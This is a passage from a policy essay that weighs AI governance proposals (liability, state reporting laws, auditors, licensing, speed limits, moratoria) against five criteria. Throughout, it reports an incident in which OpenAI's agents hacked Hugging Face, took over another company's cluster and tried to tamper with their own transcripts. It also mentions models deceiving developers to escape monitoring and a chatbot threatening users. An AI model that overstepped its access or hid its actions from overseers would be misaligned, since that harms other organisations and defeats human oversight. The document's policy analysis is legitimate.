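- it stole other people's property.

Suppose the attack on Hugging Face did $20 million of harm, M is $10 million and F is 2. OpenAI's agents acted on their own and took over another company's computing cluster. If a court counted only those two conditions, OpenAI would owe (10 + 20) × 2² = $120 million. If it also found that the agents had a wide range of abilities and that OpenAI had monitored them negligently, OpenAI would owe $480 million. Because each condition doubles the damages, the lawyers would argue over every one. The monitoring condition also requires the court to decide whether OpenAI was negligent, although liability is supposed to be strict.

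Hanson would require AI owners to carry insurance if they might owe more in damages than they could pay. If the risk is low, near misses should be rare, payouts small and insurance cheap. But companies would have to pay premiums before anything went wrong, and those premiums could be high even if the risk is low. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion of damages and the true chance of a claim is 0.1% a year, which makes a fair premium $1 million. An insurer with no past cases might fear that the chance is 2% and charge $20 million. Some companies might find no cover at all, since the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

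### Can liability prevent a harm that no company could pay for?

Liability normally encourages care because a company expects to pay for the damage it does. This incentive is too weak when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million a year. Compulsory insurance raises the amount it can pay, but no insurer could cover $1 trillion. Liability also couldn't be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone.

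Damages for near misses reduce the problem. If the developer also has a 20% chance each year of a near miss that costs it $2 billion, its expected loss rises by $400 million, to $500 million. To make the developer face the full expected harm, the damages for each near miss would have to be almost $50 billion, which it can't pay either. So the proposal would strengthen the developer's incentive to be careful, but not enough.

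The scheme also relies on near misses happening before a disaster, and on people finding out about them. An AI system that waited until it was sure to win would produce no warning. High damages for a near miss also give a company a reason to hide it, which conflicts with protecting companies that report problems promptly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to predict human extinction from AI, responded that he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

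American nuclear law has dealt with a similar problem since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a power plant buys about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes, up to a total of around $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability there. Operators owe these contributions only if an accident happens, and each has a reason to care whether the others are safe. A similar pool could make AI developers watch one another. But the Fukushima accident of 2011 has cost Japan well over $100 billion, so even the nuclear pool is too small for the worst accidents, and an engineered pandemic could cost far more.

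### How close to free are these policies?

The early measures would probably cost AI companies little, but the burden on everyone else is harder to dismiss. Winter and Bullock call their programme radical because they think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, the 5% chance of some benefit would justify the spending a thousand times over.

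The size of the benefit matters, though. Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 5% chance of working, and would then reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. The programme breaks even only if a catastrophe would cost at least $200 trillion, which is less than two years of the world's economic output. That may well be a good investment, but a thousandfold return would require a loss of $200 quadrillion. The argument also assumes enormous stakes, while IFP's third criterion concerns the future in which they turn out not to be enormous. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would be redundant if AI stopped improving, so a government that spent without limit on them could not call them low-regret.

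The programme also needs legislators' time and experts, which money can't always buy. Several of the essay's measures need legislation, and by its count Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. Time spent on AI whistleblowers leaves legislators less time for other issues. Winter and Bullock also want governments to recruit more experts than they currently need, so that a reserve is ready for an emergency, but many of those people would otherwise be making AI systems safer.

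Small duties can grow as well. After the Enron scandal, US law required public companies to report on their own financial controls. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that this would cost an average company about $91,000 a year, not counting auditors' fees. Two years later, a survey of 217 companies found an average of about $3 million, also excluding those fees. The surveyed companies were larger than average, but that is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference. Emailing an AI report costs almost nothing. The expense is in the tests it describes, and officials may ask for more tests each year. Winter and Bullock themselves want to add independent audits once the reporting rules are in place. Congress could limit this growth by capping the hours a report may take and requiring the agency to publish what companies spent.

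### Why governments neglect resilience

If resilience is useful whatever happens with AI, governments ought to have invested in it already. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the neglect to the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress must provide money, agencies must share information, and thousands of hospitals, utilities and local governments must improve their own defences. Decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made the US government bad at this sort of work. As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor note that people on both sides of the AI debate support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the federal government had adopted nothing concrete by May 2026. Restricting AI companies looks easier than building resilience because the president can do it alone, and it is morally satisfying because the burden falls on those who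 create the risk.

American water systems illustrate the first part of this explanation. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states and two industry groups challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it in October. In November, hackers linked to Iran took over a device at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, probably by using its default password. Staff switched to manual control and the water kept flowing. An inspector checking cybersecurity might well have noticed the password.

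But the agency had acted without Congress, so acting alone isn't always easier. Rules on DNA screening have had similar trouble. In 2024 the White House issued rules that would have made federally funded researchers buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement.

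Voters may also discourage preparation. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra studied natural disasters and US elections between 1988 and 2004. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, even though $1 of preparation saved about $15 of later damage. If politicians expect the same with AI, they will neglect resilience even where procedures are simple. The better administration that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would then not be enough. Governments would also need to combine preparation with benefits that voters notice, for example by replacing a hospital's old computers with systems that are harder to attack and that shorten the wait for an appointment.

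## How do actual proposals fare when all five criteria are applied?

Resilience restricts nobody, so it passes the criteria fairly easily. Proposals aimed at AI developers are harder to judge. Five of them, from mildest to strictest, are mandatory reporting, auditors who work inside the companies, government licences for new models, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, and a moratorium on frontier training. IFP's criteria are easier to apply under short names:

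- **Target:** restrict only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- **Diffusion:** don't slow the spread of existing AI.
- **Cost:** cost little, or bring other benefits, if the danger proves unlikely.
- **Caution:** don't put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- **Abuse:** don't create powers that somebody is likely to misuse.

### Three state laws on reporting

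Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but three states have.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties in January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
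| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

All three put their main duties on "large frontier developers". In California, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this means a company that has used more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations) to train a model and took in over $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must:

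- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger;
- let employees who work on these risks report dangers without retaliation.

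A company that has trained a model of that size but earns less must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the law's penalty clause covers only the large developers. The law does not cover a small company that retrains someone else's published model, because that company has not used 10²⁶ operations itself.

New York and Illinois borrowed most of these duties. Illinois was the first state to add a yearly independent third-party audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits and the safety frameworks become compulsory in 2028. Carahsoft, a software distributor, says in a summary that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and that the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days. But the developer hires the auditor,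 and in the Gujarat experiment, factories that hired their own auditors got flattering reports.

### Will the state laws survive?

In December 2026 California's law is in force and the other two are about to take effect. Opponents have tried several times to override state AI laws at the federal level. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides state laws that conflict with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither of these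 executive actions is a statute.

Political pressure has worked better. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a bill much like California's was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

Congress could still override the three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have suspended state rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, calls three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan,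 proposed letting states keep any rules that protect people more than the federal law does.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so her version has better prospects from January, though Trump could veto it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems build new models with little human involvement.

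### How reporting scores

Reporting does well on target, diffusion and cost. The three laws don't stop anyone from training a model or using an existing one. California's legislators noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the added work is modest. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but this is very weak evidence against three laws that affect a few large developers. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and most of the sum is tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption, based on its own assumptions.

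The caution criterion is less straightforward. California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a company that promises more has more ways to be fined. A lawyer might sensibly advise a careful company to write a vaguer framework. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue, so this effect is probably small, but the fine is also unlikely to change a hasty company's plans.

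California's law is fairly safe from abuse. Only the state attorney general can seek a penalty, and a court has to award it. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but the state may pass them to the federal government, where an official could use them against the company.

These laws still leave officials knowing little about automated AI R&D. The Institute for Progress notes that neither California's law nor New York's requires any disclosure specific to it. California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. It mostly covers death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

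IFP reads the law as not covering the attack on Hugging Face. That reading is open to dispute, because GovAI reports that the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, and OpenAI was testing their hacking rather than their honesty. But each developer decides for itself whether it has anything to report, and OpenAI could have reached IFP's conclusion in good faith.

GovAI would require companies to report what share of research contributions comes from AI systems, how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers. IFP wants companies to publish most of this voluntarily. A confidential report to the government would cost little more than the reports California already requires and would protect commercial secrets, so GovAI's version could also pass the criteria.

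### Auditors inside the companies

GovAI's paper of 28 September 2026 also proposes embedded auditors, who would work inside a company instead of visiting once a year. Alan Chan and Christoph Winter wrote it with 20 others, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*, so the paper doesn't commit their employers.

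GovAI proposes that governments consider requiring independent third parties to evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or to work inside the company and "audit or supervise" its research. The third parties could be accredited private auditors or government bodies. The requirement would most likely apply to companies whose systems are the best at AI research or pass some threshold of ability. GovAI bases the idea on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

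GovAI doesn't say who would choose and pay the auditors, what they could see, whom they would tell, or what the threshold would be. It also doesn't choose between auditors, who report what they find, and supervisors, who may be able to order changes.

The nuclear commission keeps inspectors at every plant but moves them on after seven years at most, so that they don't become too close to the operator. On-site auditors can still miss important problems. The bank regulator had examiners at Wells Fargo while the bank's employees were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2017 the regulator's own review found that examiners had learned of about 700 whistleblower complaints in 2010 and failed to follow them up properly.

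Anthropic and OpenAI have promised something similar. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. MK's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reported in October that both companies had agreed to independent evaluation. Neither company appears to have said publicly who the evaluators are, how many have started or what they are allowed to see, so outsiders can't tell how far the companies have kept these promises.

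Auditors who only report would meet the target and diffusion criteria, because they restrict nothing and don't affect customers. They would also be fairly cheap. Ten auditors at each of five companies, at $400,000 per auditor, would cost $20 million a year, about a quarter of the $84 million a year that IFP wants for CAISI. If the danger proved unlikely, the auditors could still check companies' claims about security. The main hidden drawback is that an auditor might leak or sell research secrets.

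A legal duty would also meet the caution criterion better than the present promises, because a company that volunteers to let auditors in gives up some secrecy while its rivals keep theirs. How well it meets the abuse criterion depends largely on whether the auditors have power to stop anything. IFP wants government staff inside the companies, but only to observe and advise.

### Licences for new models

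Under a licensing law, a developer may not release a frontier model until the government approves it. Altman recommended a licensing agency to a Senate committee in May 2023. The US Food and Drug Administration licenses drugs this way and aims to finish a standard review in ten months, by which time many AI models are out of date.

A release licence would fail the target criterion because it would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones and would not cover internal use, where automated AI R&D takes place and where the attack on Hugging Face began. A government could license internal use as well, but a company that tries out new versions every week would then need approval all the time.

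Licensing would let models already on the market stay there, so it would meet the diffusion criterion if "existing" means released. If "existing" means trained, every review would delay the spread of an existing capability. The delay would also count against licensing under the cost criterion, since customers would wait whether or not the model turned out to be dangerous.

A licensing requirement applies to careless companies as well as careful ones, and a careful company may get approval faster because it already has the test results. But small companies may find the process too expensive, and the law wouldn't cover research in foreign laboratories. Licensing does badly on the abuse criterion because an official can punish a company by delaying its licence.

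A lighter design would let developers release models by default but let the government stop dangerous ones. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and one is dangerous. An eight-week licence review would delay all 20, a total of 160 weeks. If officials could halt individual models instead, they might delay only the dangerous one, but they would have to recognise it in time. A halt comes too late once the developer has published the weights, so officials would need notice before publication.

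### A speed limit on capability growth

GovAI's web summary proposes a "speed limit on capabilities growth". The paper itself suggests limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, as one possible condition for continuing to develop or deploy AI. It doesn't specify how to measure the increase, how large an increase to allow, over what period, or who would enforce the limit.

A simple model in the supplement to GovAI's paper helps show what such a limit might do. Let *A* be the quality of AI software. If AI systems did all the research, *A* would grow according to

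d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + λ − β),

where λ measures how much additional researchers speed up discovery, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and *c* is a constant. If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates. If it is smaller, progress slows down.

GovAI averages estimates from three fields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of *A* takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, research is going ten times as fast after about 17 months.

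Suppose a law allowed *A* to double at most once every three months. The first two doublings would take 4.5 and 3.4 months, so the limit would not affect them, but it would slow every later one. After 17 months *A* would have doubled five times instead of nine, reaching 32 times its starting value rather than about 500. Progress would still be faster than it is today.

If β turned out to be larger than λ, the limit would never take effect. That is quite possible, because the 90% range for λ/β extends below 1 in two of the three fields. The model also ignores shortages of data and computing power, which could slow progress further. A limit set well above today's pace therefore does well on cost, since companies would lose almost nothing beyond the cost of the measurements if rapid acceleration never came. A limit at or below today's pace would cost much more.

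Nobody could enact the limit in this example, because nobody knows how to measure *A*. GovAI concedes that it is unclear how to combine efficiency gains and new abilities into one number. A developer also can't be sure what a model can do until after training it. If tests then showed that the model had exceeded the limit, the company might have to delete it, lock it away or wait before using it, but the paper doesn't specify which.

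A general limit fails the target criterion because it would treat a sudden improvement in mathematics the same as one in hacking. A limit on dangerous abilities alone would do better. Both limits would leave existing AI in use.

A speed limit that applied only in the United States would fail the caution criterion. IFP expects that the government could enforce limits at home today by threatening legal action, but that American companies might then fall behind Chinese ones. For this reason, GovAI wants governments to prepare verification tools and international agreements.

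A published formula leaves officials less discretion to abuse than a licence does. But they would have to choose the tests and revise them as models improved, and each revision could help one company and hurt another. GovAI warns that a badly designed mechanism might let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one.

### A moratorium

A moratorium stops all frontier training until a fixed date or until a condition is met, such as proof that developers can control their systems. A fixed date may arrive before anyone has solved the problem, and whoever decides whether a condition has been met can prolong the moratorium indefinitely.

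It fails the target criterion because it also stops harmless training, and the cost criterion because it would delay the benefits of new models even if the danger were imaginary. That delay matters less to someone who thinks, as Christiano (2026) does in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that building AI as fast as possible would make an AI takeover about as likely as not.

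Diffusion is less of a problem than people might expect if a moratorium covers only training, because hospitals and firms can keep using existing models and developers may have more chips to run them on. A ban on building data centres doesn't have this advantage.

A national moratorium fails on caution because it would hand the lead to countries that ignored it. A verified global moratorium would pass because it would bind careless countries too. On abuse, a flat ban has one advantage over licensing, which is that officials have no approvals to sell or withhold. But governments would be tempted to exempt their own military projects, and a global ban would need inspectors with far-reaching access.

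### The verdicts

An asterisk in the table marks a verdict that the sources don't settle, usually because nobody has specified the proposal fully. The other verdicts follow from the text of a law, the basic design of a proposal or IFP's reasoning.

| Proposal | Target | Diffusion | Cost | Caution | Abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Narrow pass* | Pass* |
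| Embedded auditors | Pass | Pass | Pass* | Pass if compulsory* | Pass if they only report* |
| Licence before release | Fail | Depends on what "existing" means* | Fail* | Unclear* | Fail* |
| Speed limit | Fail if general | Pass | Pass if set well above today's pace* | Fail if national | Unclear* |
| Moratorium on training | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail if national | Unclear* |

Reporting requirements and auditors who can't stop research are the only proposals that meet all five criteria. Many of the other verdicts depend on details, so a legislator can't judge a proposal by its name alone. For example, a limit on how fast AI's hacking ability can grow, verified by several countries, might do better than a badly written reporting law.

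### Where the criteria conflict

Some of the failures are hard to repair because improving a policy on one criterion makes it worse on another.

A rule has to bind careless companies to protect careful ones, and that takes strong enforcement powers. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, so a company in a hurry can treat it as a fee. A government could raise the fine to $1 billion or let inspectors shut down a training run. Either would protect careful competitors much better, but would also let a vindictive official do much more harm. The problem is worse between countries, since neither side can fine the other and both would need to admit foreign inspectors.

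Restricting only dangerous research requires detailed information about safe research too. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments a month, of which ten are dangerous. Compliance with a rule that stops all 1,000 is easy to check, perhaps from the electricity bill. To stop only the ten, somebody has to examine all 1,000. The examiners would learn nearly everything the company knows, which a competitor would pay for and a hostile official could exploit. The government could reduce this risk by having outside auditors examine the experiments and report only the dangerous ones, but it would then have to trust the auditors.

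Exempting existing AI from restrictions can also leave a dangerous model in use. Suppose researchers discover in March that a model on sale since January can guide a beginner through making a deadly virus. Read literally, IFP's criteria give little support for withdrawing it. The target criterion allows limits on "AI development activities", but customers who use a finished model aren't developing anything. The diffusion criterion protects existing capabilities and makes no exception for dangerous ones.

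IFP surely doesn't intend this result, and its wording allows some slowdown, since it asks governments only to "minimize" it. A government could keep the power to withdraw released models, though the disputed order against Fable 5 is a reason to define that power narrowly.

### Requirements or weights?

IFP writes that any intervention "should meet" all five criteria, which makes them requirements, so a policy that fails one is out, however well it does on the others. If the criteria were weights instead, a large enough benefit could justify accepting a serious failure. But IFP describes the criteria in terms of degree, such as "low costs" and "likely to be misused", so officials still have to decide where to set the thresholds.

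A US limit on how fast AI's dangerous capabilities may grow, set well above today's pace, shows why it matters whether the criteria are requirements. As a national measure, it fails the caution criterion. If the criteria are requirements, the government must reject the limit even if officials become 90% sure that capabilities are about to grow dangerously fast.

Now treat the criteria as weights, with invented numbers. Measuring capabilities costs 1 whether or not fast growth comes. If it does come, the limit prevents harm worth 40 but loses 15 because China gains ground. With *p* as the probability of fast growth, the limit is worth

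*p* × (40 − 15) − 1,

which is positive when *p* is above 4%. If China's gains would cost 35 instead of 15, the threshold rises to 20%. If they would cost more than 40, the limit is never worth having. The verdict now depends on the disputed probability and on how much a Chinese lead would matter, about which people disagree just as strongly.

The five criteria avoid these disputes, so a government can use them before its advisers agree. But they measure only what a policy costs and whom it might hurt, not how much danger it removes, so doing nothing would satisfy all five. Even if legislators use the criteria only to rule out bad policies, they need a separate estimate of how much each remaining policy would help.

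A government could also treat the criteria as requirements for measures that take effect now, such as reporting and auditors, and as weights for measures that take effect only after a trigger. For example, Congress might pass a speed limit that stays inactive until auditors report growth above an agreed rate. By then officials would have better evidence about *p*, and they could ask China to adopt the same limit before it took effect. They would also have to decide in advance what to do if China refused.

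## Are low-regret measures enough if the risk turns out to be large?

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%, and reporting duties, auditors and better hospital security together cut it by a tenth. That is an excellent return for cheap measures, but it leaves a risk of 18%, which hardly anyone would accept from a power station. A much stricter policy would do far better in that case, so choosing only the cheap measures would mean large regret. Some people conclude that governments should do much more now, while others think even these measures go too far.

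### How a cheap measure can delay a stronger one

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Nobody had yet observed the damage. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, which was fairly cheap because manufacturers had substitutes, but other uses kept growing. Around 1980, when further rules looked unlikely, the chemical company DuPont stopped looking for replacements. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production.

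The early ban did some good and didn't stop governments from doing more later. But it seems to have reduced the pressure on them to act for several years, and the ozone layer is still recovering. The delay was tolerable because the damage built up over decades. A similar delay might be too long for AI if capabilities began to jump every week.

### The argument for a verified halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI until people know how to control it. Its researchers argue that developers cannot yet ensure that a system far more capable than humans would do what it was intended to do, and that if such a system escaped control, people could not correct the mistake and try again. In their view, every country would have to stop, because the danger would be the same whichever country built the system.

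In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's reporting law. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing models.

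Waiting would make such a treaty harder to enforce. Inspectors look for chips, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips that dangerous training needs. If that number falls by two thirds a year, a system that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 120 in four years, few enough to hide in an office building. A government that now builds the means to slow AI, but decides later whether to use them, may find that they no longer work.

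Supporters of preparation can reply that no such treaty is available. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will doesn't exist yet, and a halt would need many of the same inspectors and chip records as milder limits. Fist and colleagues say that even their preferred form of pacing will be impossible without preparation now. Anthropic, which doesn't want to stop immediately, called in June 2026 for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Someone who wants a halt therefore has good reason to support low-regret measures too, as long as legislators don't treat them as a substitute.

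The case for an immediate halt depends mostly on MIRI's claim about control. People who expect developers to gradually learn to control AI by building and studying stronger systems think a halt would give up large benefits and some of the knowledge needed to make AI safe.

### Preparing for a danger that hasn't appeared

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the urgency behind a halt. In their 2025 essay on AI as a normal technology, they call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before better measurements ruled out an impact. They consider nuclear war different because no amount of observation now would settle whether it will happen.

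*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project forecasters behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the distinction doesn't hold up because forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one.

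AI Futures Project also recalls early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. Some people extrapolated its growth and expected a pandemic. Others noted that most alarming extrapolations fail and that this one relied on unproven assumptions. The second group followed a sensible rule but was wrong that time. The forecasters accept that they could have chosen a scare that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and they object only to treating great uncertainty as proof of safety.

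Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for whatever comes after normal AI, but they compare the wait to the time between the first factories and electricity. The forecasters take this to mean 50 to 100 years, and they also argue that some preparation would be worthwhile even if the danger is that distant. For example, doctors who overprescribed antibiotics decades ago left today's patients facing bacteria that almost no drug can kill.

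The comparison with antibiotics is imperfect because doctors knew early on what to avoid. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that misusing penicillin would produce resistant bacteria. Nobody knows with similar confidence what would make a superintelligent system safe, so a government that acted on today's theories might prepare for the wrong thing. This is a good argument for spending on research and measurement first, and Narayanan and Kapoor would largely accept it.

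The forecasters call Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies" because the two groups share many policy recommendations, including incident reporting and international cooperation. They disagree about what to do when preventing a catastrophe conflicts with another goal, such as economic growth. Low-regret measures mostly avoid that conflict, which makes them easier to agree on but leaves the hardest decisions for later.

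### Waiting for proof

Demands for evidence can delay even the measures that would produce it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries kept calling for more research whenever governments considered acting. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence".

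Their AI example is SB 1047, the California safety bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", but agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

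Waiting may not produce the missing evidence, because companies hold much of it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because a court might later see the documents. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke up on its tenth launch in 1986.

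Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They propose 15 such goals:

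- Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks.
- Developers would register frontier models and document nine things in all, counting the registration: each model's basic features, internal and independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures.
- The public would see redacted versions of these documents and officials the full ones, and courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its peers.
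- Developers would label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals and the United States only one, the institute.

The veto is a less clear example of the problem than tobacco. SB 1047 contained process rules, but it would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing such a ban. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which left out the ban and kept much of the reporting. Before signing it, he heard from a group of expert advisers he had appointed, co-led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Casper and colleagues had criticised her and four others for calling for evidence-based policy without disclosing their ties to industry. Her group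 nevertheless recommended more disclosure by developers, so calls for evidence-based policy aren't always an excuse for doing nothing.

Evidence-seeking rules can reveal that a danger is growing, but they don't require a government to respond.

### Does even preparation go too far?

The economist James Broughel gives the opposite warning in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*. He worries about "Pascal's mugging", an argument in which the harm is so large that even a tiny chance of preventing it seems to justify any cost. If officials value a life at $10 million, a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving all eight billion people alive is worth $80 million. If they also count ten million billion people who might live in the future, it is worth $100 trillion, close to the world's yearly output.

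Broughel wants regulators to show that a problem exists and that the proposed remedy works before they compare costs and benefits. He would consider legal restrictions reasonable for AI software that was likely to give people an easy way to make dangerous pathogens. Otherwise he prefers to wait and deal with risks as they emerge, presuming that early signs of trouble would appear before a catastrophe.

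The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) agrees with part of this. He argues that a high risk doesn't by itself justify a policy, because the case for one depends on its chance of averting the harm. An asteroid certain to hit the Earth would be no reason to fund a useless telescope. But he thinks people can realistically influence AI, partly because a few laboratories make most of the important decisions.

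The case for spending more doesn't depend on counting future people either. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. If an American faces a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster within 20 years, and a life is valued at $10 million, removing that risk is worth $100,000, or $5,000 a year. That is more than 5% of US output per person. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios it models, even if future generations count for nothing. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, more than 3,000 times what IFP wants for CAISI.

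These calculations assume that the money would reduce the risk, so Broughel's demand for proof that a remedy works is harder to answer than his demand for proof of a problem. Proof of a problem became easier to give about three years after he wrote, when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. His demand for proof that a remedy works is also a fair challenge to supporters of a halt, who have to show that countries would obey it.

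He also worries that governments will use whatever capacity they build. He predicts that an AI commission would look for ways to justify its existence. People who expect rapid AI progress can share this worry. Dean Ball considered most governance proposals premature in September 2025, even though he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that general superintelligence was 80–90% likely within 20 years.

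Casper and colleagues reply that process rules lead to stricter rules only if the information they produce persuades policymakers. That is too reassuring, because officials may also use a tool simply because they have it. The United States created an emergency oil reserve in 1975 in case foreign suppliers cut it off, and Congress later sold some of the oil to pay for unrelated spending. By contrast, since 1980 the government has required young men to register for a possible military draft but has not drafted anyone.

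Preparations for AI are probably safer when they have few other uses, like a list of potential soldiers and unlike a stock of oil. Few officials would be tempted to use a set of tests for virus-making skills for another purpose, but a register of everyone who owns AI chips would also interest tax inspectors and spies.

### Triggers as a compromise

A trigger postpones strict measures until there is evidence for them, and commits the government to act once the evidence arrives. In September 2024 Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed that AI companies make "if-then commitments". If a model gains a specified dangerous ability, the developer must delay the model until specified safeguards are in place. One of his examples was a model that could guide a beginner through making a weapon of mass destruction. Like IFP's thresholds, such commitments can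 win over people who doubt the danger.

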